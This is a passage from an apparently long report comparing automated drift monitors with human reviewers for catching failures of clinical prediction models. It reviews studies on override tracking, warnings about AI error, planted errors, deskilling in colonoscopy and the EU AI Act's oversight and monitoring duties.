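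It is too early to conclude that hospitals should monitor only outputs. Output measures best predicted how much worse the models' probabilities became, but a measure based on the internal descriptions best predicted how much worse the models became at ranking patients. Both models had also failed the quality standard the researchers set beforehand, and artificial blur is not the same as a new scanner.

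Harmless shifts also occur in real hospitals. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) followed six models at two German hospitals up to 2021. Alerts did not surge during the pandemic, unlike at Michigan. The predicted probabilities for sepsis and delirium drifted away from the real frequencies, but neither the AUROC nor the models' estimated usefulness for decisions changed significantly. A monitor strict enough to react to that drift would have prompted action on models that still worked.

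A two-sample test will detect differences too small to matter if it has enough records, and it misses large ones if it has few. Using several monitors also adds false alarms. Zafar and colleagues recommend an audit if any of four checks gives a warning. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be at least one false alarm 19% of the time.

### Changes that leave the data looking normal

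Tests that don't use outcome labels cannot detect some failures. In pure concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, but the distribution of inputs does not. The model computes its outputs from the inputs, so their distribution stays the same too. A test on either will raise an alarm only by chance, however many records it uses. Most real shifts also change the inputs somewhat, but the test responds to that change and not to the changed relationship that causes the errors.

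Counting errors solves this in principle, but automated monitors, like human reviewers, can't identify an error until the outcome is known. Both miss errors in cases whose outcomes nobody learns.

Reviewers' strongest advantage over software is that they sometimes know the cause of a shift before it affects the data. If the laboratory announces a more sensitive troponin test, a doctor can warn that the heart-attack score may be wrong before any patient is scored using the new test. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists software updates and changes in hospital procedures among the signals that staff should watch.

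### No direct comparison

No trial appears to have exposed a drift monitor and human reviewers to the same failures and measured which flagged them first. Even accounts of how hospitals monitor their models are scarce. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that the Mayo Clinic has put 17 radiology algorithms into use, and they found few other reports of practical experience.

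Advocates of automated monitors often assume that human review is weak. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that clinicians check models manually and sporadically, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline in performance. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* makes a similar criticism of informal feedback and incident reports. Both descriptions are plausible, but neither is a measurement of how long people take to notice a decline.

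The evidence so far suggests the following pattern. The entries are expectations, not test results.

| Failure | Test on inputs or outputs | Count of errors | Reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometers switch to Fahrenheit | Detects it within days | Detects it once outcomes arrive | Probably notice soon if they see patients |
| New diagnosis codes | Detects them almost at once | Detects the decline later | Notice only if they know the model uses codes |
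| Same inputs, new relation to the outcome | Detects it only by chance | Detects it with enough outcomes | Notice if they learn of the cause |
| One convincingly falsified scan | Very unlikely to detect it | Very unlikely to detect it | Sometimes notice |
| A patient with an unrecorded exception, such as the broken leg | Can't detect it | Can't detect it | Can correct it if they know the fact |

Software should detect a change faster than human reviewers whenever the change appears in data it already collects. Across the 24 hospitals in the sepsis study, the share of patients with alerts rose from 9% to 11% within a week of the first COVID-19 case. With more than 8,000 patients, that rise is about six standard deviations if patients are independent, so a monitor could have raised an alarm a week or more before the total number of alerts became a burden. But most of the early rise came from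 a fall in the number of patients in the hospitals, so the faster alarm would also have been less informative.

In Allegheny County, an automated monitor would probably have found the problem much faster than people did. By comparing the live data with the training data, it could have detected in the first weeks that there were far too many zeros, instead of after two and a half years. The faults in Claude are a counterexample, because users complained about worse answers that Anthropic's own tests had missed.

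False alarms are easier to control in software than in human reviewers, although the rates in *KAISEN* show that they can still be frequent. The false alarm rate for human reviewers is unknown.

Monitors that don't need labels take little work to run once built, whereas producing labels takes a lot of work. According to *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, hospitals currently monitor radiology software by having radiologists laboriously label scans afterwards. A monitor also avoids the loss c in the break-even formula, because it never overrides a correct recommendation.

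### Someone has to deal with the alert

Automated monitors can detect drift but don't correct it. Kore and colleagues note that no trustworthy automated method explains what caused a drift, and that hospitals need guidance on what to do after an alarm. Automatic retraining, as in Toronto, avoids waiting for a person, but Subasri and colleagues warn that a retrained model may lose what it had learned or learn from the effects of its own predictions.

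The American retailer Target had to adjust its monitor to the number of people available. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model rates whether the shop's product recommendations make sense and raises alerts for people to check. On pairs of products that experts had labelled, one version found 58% of the bad recommendations, and 53% of its alerts were correct. Another version found 75%, and 57% of its alerts were correct. Target chose the first version, although it was less accurate, partly because it raised fewer alerts and the staff could keep up with them. In over six months, the monitor led people to two confirmed faults.

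### Sending unusual cases to people

An institution can combine software and human review through selective referral. The model handles ordinary cases alone and passes unusual or uncertain ones to a reviewer.

The break-even formula shows when this helps. Suppose the software refers a share r₁ of ordinary cases and a share r₂ of cases affected by a shift. Review then costs r₁·c on ordinary cases and gains r₂·k·d·u on shifted ones, so the break-even share becomes

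s > r₁·c / (r₁·c + r₂·k·d·u).

With the earlier values of c = 2, u = 40, d = 0.5 and k = 1, reviewing every case is worthwhile if at least 9% of cases are shifted. If the software refers 5% of ordinary cases and 50% of shifted ones to reviewers, this threshold falls to 1%. If it refers 5% of both, the threshold is 9% again, because the referred cases are no more likely to be shifted than cases overall.

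Referral therefore depends on the software recognising unusual cases, which it often does badly. Li and colleagues tested a standard detector on pictures of dogs, and it did little better than guessing. Abou Mrad and colleagues write that AI systems that check medical notes cannot refer failures they don't recognise. Reviewers also never see the cases the software doesn't refer, so they can't notice when it starts getting them wrong.

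The number of referrals can help detect drift. For one of Eniolade's kidney-disease models, the share of patients for whom the model returned an empty set of answers rose from about 3% to about half at the new hospital. An automated alarm set to go off at two or more empty sets among five patients would have detected this change 81% of the time, with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

### Disagreement as a warning

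A monitor can also count how often reviewers disagree with the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* recommends that senior clinicians and safety teams look for clusters of overrides every week or month, and after any incident or system update. Unlike outcomes, overrides are available immediately. If reviewers normally override 10% of recommendations and a shift raises this to 15%, detecting the change takes about 250 cases, by the same formula used for the doubled error rate. The office in that example, where forty reviewers handle 800 cases a week, would collect them in two working days.

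Tracking how often reviewers reject the AI's advice can detect drift even if no reviewer realises that anything has changed. Peters and Scharlau's participants rejected 14% of the correct advice and 55% of the wrong advice. If those rates held throughout, they rejected 18% of all advice while the AI was right 90% of the time, and 24% after its accuracy fell to 75%. Detecting that rise takes about 260 decisions, or two from each of the 131 participants.

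Overrides are least reliable as a signal of drift when reviewers have learned to defer to the model, or when their knowledge is as outdated as the model's. Overrides may also rise when the model hasn't become less accurate, for example because of new staff, a newspaper story about AI mistakes, or an update that makes the model better than its reviewers. To distinguish these causes from drift, someone has to check a sample of cases to see whether the model or the reviewer was right. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend including cases where the model and reviewer agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

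## Measures meant to make review catch failures

Even a good drift monitor leaves some failures for people to catch, such as an error about a patient whose unusual circumstances are not in any record. To help reviewers catch a model's mistakes, researchers have told them how accurate it is, warned them about errors and let them practise spotting its faults. Institutions can also plant known errors among real cases, or give reviewers the original records. A good measure raises d (the share of a failure's added errors that reviewers reverse) without raising c (the accuracy they lose on ordinary cases). This is hard because making people more suspicious of a model tends to raise both.

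### Telling reviewers how accurate the model is

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, had 545 Americans read transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. Participants guessed who the real person was in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right in one, two or three of the five, depending on the group. About half of the participants knew how many it got right before deciding whether to switch. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy.

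| AI's accuracy | Participants who didn't know it | Participants who knew it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | +10 points | +10 points |

Only the loss of 5 points and the two gains of 10 were statistically significant. People who didn't know the figure expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, whichever version they had, and they switched to the worst AI's guesses almost as often as to the best one's. Disclosing the figure made people rely less on the worst AI, which reduced the harm it did, and they still got the full benefit of the best one.

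However, the figure was the AI's score on the same transcripts the participants saw. A hospital usually has only the accuracy the vendor measured before the sale, which may be far too high after a shift. Disclosure protects against distribution shift only if somebody keeps the figure current, which requires outcome labels. A hospital that knew its model's accuracy had fallen sharply could also just switch the model off.

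### Warning that the model can be wrong

Warning reviewers that an AI can make mistakes doesn't require a current figure. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used the same kind of task as the earlier experiment in which people kept making a biased AI's mistakes after the AI was removed. In the first of three experiments, 175 students diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a tissue sample. An AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten of them, all with the same mix of cells. The students then judged 25 samples without the AI. The table shows how often they misjudged samples with that mix.

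| What the students read about the AI | Errors with the AI's wrong advice | Errors after the AI was gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |

The two statements about accuracy contain the same information, and the difference between the groups that received them was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that hospitals should mention errors instead of successes. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group, in the second half of the samples with advice. The warning did not noticeably make people reject correct advice.

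A general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" also reduced errors in the second experiment, with 198 people recruited online. Warned participants made errors on about 17% of the samples with wrong advice, compared with about 30% for the others. In the third experiment, warned participants still made more errors than people who had no AI, so the warning undid only part of the harm.

Peters and Scharlau's instruction to be sceptical, by contrast, barely changed how much wrong advice people accepted. The most likely reason is that their task was much harder. A warning makes people rely more on their own judgement, which helps if they can see which colour of cell is more common, but not if they can hardly tell a photograph from a fake. A warning should therefore help a nurse catch errors caused by faulty thermometers more than errors caused by a new disease.

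Knowing how often an AI is wrong doesn't seem to be enough to keep people from following its wrong advice. In the first experiment, the uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate, yet they followed its wrong advice most often. In the second, 82% of the unwarned participants said afterwards that they had noticed errors. Regularly asking reviewers whether the model seems to be making mistakes, instead of waiting for them to complain, may therefore be an easy way to get more reports of errors.

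### Practice at finding a model's faults

If general warnings are too vague, people might learn more from practice with examples. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. An AI gave them advice and highlighted the words that had influenced it. The advice was right on eight of ten reviews both before and after the practice.

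During the practice, participants worked through eight more reviews. They corrected misleading highlights, said whether the AI was right and then saw the correct answer. Their accuracy fell from 67% before the practice to 63% after it. When they had been wrong and the AI right, they adopted its answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. When they had been right and the AI wrong, they kept their own answer 61% of the time, down from 64%. In terms of the break-even formula, c seems to have risen while d did not improve.

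The practice may not have caused the fall. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback, and the changes in its reliance on the AI did not differ significantly from those in the other groups. But the practice could plausibly have done harm, because the AI was wrong in half of the practice reviews. Participants already underestimated it, guessing that it was right on about six reviews in ten, and the practice did not correct that. Training that consists mostly of a model's failures may teach people that the model is bad without teaching them when it is wrong.

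### Planting errors among real cases

Airports use threat image projection to keep baggage screeners alert. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener then gets feedback on whether they spotted it. A hospital could similarly show nurses an occasional false sepsis score and correct it before anyone treats the patient.

The evidence for planting errors in a predictive model's output is mostly indirect. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, but in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, raising the share of displays that contained a tool from 2% to 10% did not help participants who could correct their last answer. The method also requires many planted errors. If a model is wrong in 1% of cases, a hospital would have to add 100 false scores to every 1,000 real ones to raise the share of errors to 10%.

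A few planted errors probably won't keep reviewers alert. In a study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists still missed 30% of the cancers planted in their ordinary work.

However, planting a small number of errors can give an institution a useful estimate of d before the model fails. If reviewers miss 30% of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate is about 17% to 43%. The estimate applies only to the kinds of error someone thought to plant, so it gives little information about failures nobody foresaw.

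A hospital could test the system-level alarm in the same way. During a drill, it could feed Fahrenheit readings into a copy of the software, show the false scores to one ward and time how long it takes somebody to report them. But staff who are used to drills may mistake a real failure for another drill. Screeners in Allegheny County already had other explanations for odd scores, and drills would give them another.

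### Evidence from real failures

Access to original records is the only one of these measures with evidence from a failure during real use, the faulty scores in Allegheny County. But the data from that case can't show how much the access helped.

The evidence for disclosure, warnings and practice comes from experiments in which participants typically spent less than an hour on the task. The AI's pattern of errors on the main tasks stayed the same throughout, except in Peters and Scharlau's test of a sceptical instruction, where the AI got worse partway through. Nobody in these experiments worked with a reliable model for months before it failed. A nurse who reads a warning on her first day may well have stopped thinking about it after a year of good scores.

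### Whether people keep the skill to work without the model

Better reviewing doesn't help once a hospital switches the model off, because people then have to do the task themselves. They carry over the model's mistakes and might also have lost skill from lack of practice. The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer.

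Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for marking suspicious growths in late 2021. The software ran on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients.

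It is hard to tell how much of this fall was a loss of skill. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 before, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients were also different. More of them were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate, but the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had had a colonoscopy. The rate fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck.

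Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged similar caution about blaming AI alone.

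Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. It seems more likely that they paid less attention on days without the software, which is one of the explanations Budzyń and colleagues suggest. If so, having people work without the model on some days looks like a doubtful way to preserve skill, because these doctors were already doing that and their results worsened on those days.

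A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
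| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before. This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI also hadn't improved their results, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

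The studies also counted different things. The Norwegian trial left out polyps under 5 millimetres, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Both results would make sense if the Polish doctors had mainly missed small growths.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that doctors do worse without AI while they still use it on other days, and recover once it is removed entirely. The speed of recovery matters because a hospital that switches off a failing model needs its doctors to perform well immediately. Each phase of the Norwegian trial lasted months, so the average for a phase could hide a decline in its first weeks.

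Longer-term evidence is limited but mostly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with such software later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

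Even if the Polish result is entirely due to lost skill, it only slightly weakens the case for review. The doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients. In the earlier example of a 100-day shift, people working alone removed half of the added errors. If they removed a fifth less, the break-even share would rise from 10% to 12%. The loss could be much larger where staff have done almost none of the work themselves for years. The colonoscopy studies can't test this, because doctors still search the bowel themselves when software is helping.

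### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act relies on several of these measures. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the Act also requires instructions for use that state how accurate a system was in testing. Institutions that use a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them shortly before then. According to Leaseurope, the European leasing federation, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The National Law Review puts credit assessment and employment in the first group and medical devices in the second. A bank's credit model would therefore fall under the earlier date, and a hospital's sepsis score under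 the later one if it counts as a medical device.

Some of the abilities that Article 14 lists are more realistic than others. People can override wrong outputs, although in many experiments they often failed to. Awareness of automation bias probably helps a little, but the participants Vicente and Matute warned still did worse than people without AI. The duty to enable overseers to notice anomalies has the weakest support. Michigan's nurses and Claude's users noticed that something had changed, but Allegheny County's screeners apparently never reported their faulty tool. A stop button helps only after somebody has noticed a problem.

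Article 14 also sets no test of whether overseers have these abilities. Vicente and Matute point out that current laws do not define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need. A provider could supply a manual, a warning and a stop button without anyone measuring how many errors the overseers catch. Planting errors would be one way to measure this. The accuracy figure in the instructions may also be out of date after a distribution shift.

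A separate duty, in Article 72, matches the evidence better. Providers must collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform for as long as those systems are in use. A drift monitor would be a natural way to do this, though the article doesn't require one or set a deadline for detecting failures. The start date is slightly unclear. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but the delayed sections contain the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so in practice the monitoring duty probably starts on the same dates.

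Providers can monitor their systems only to a limited extent, because the customer usually holds the data. A provider can count errors in a sepsis score only if hospitals tell it which patients turned out to have sepsis. The Act requires hospitals to monitor the system as the instructions describe and to inform the provider of serious problems. If the instructions leave that monitoring to the nurses who read the scores, the provider will learn only about the failures the nurses notice.
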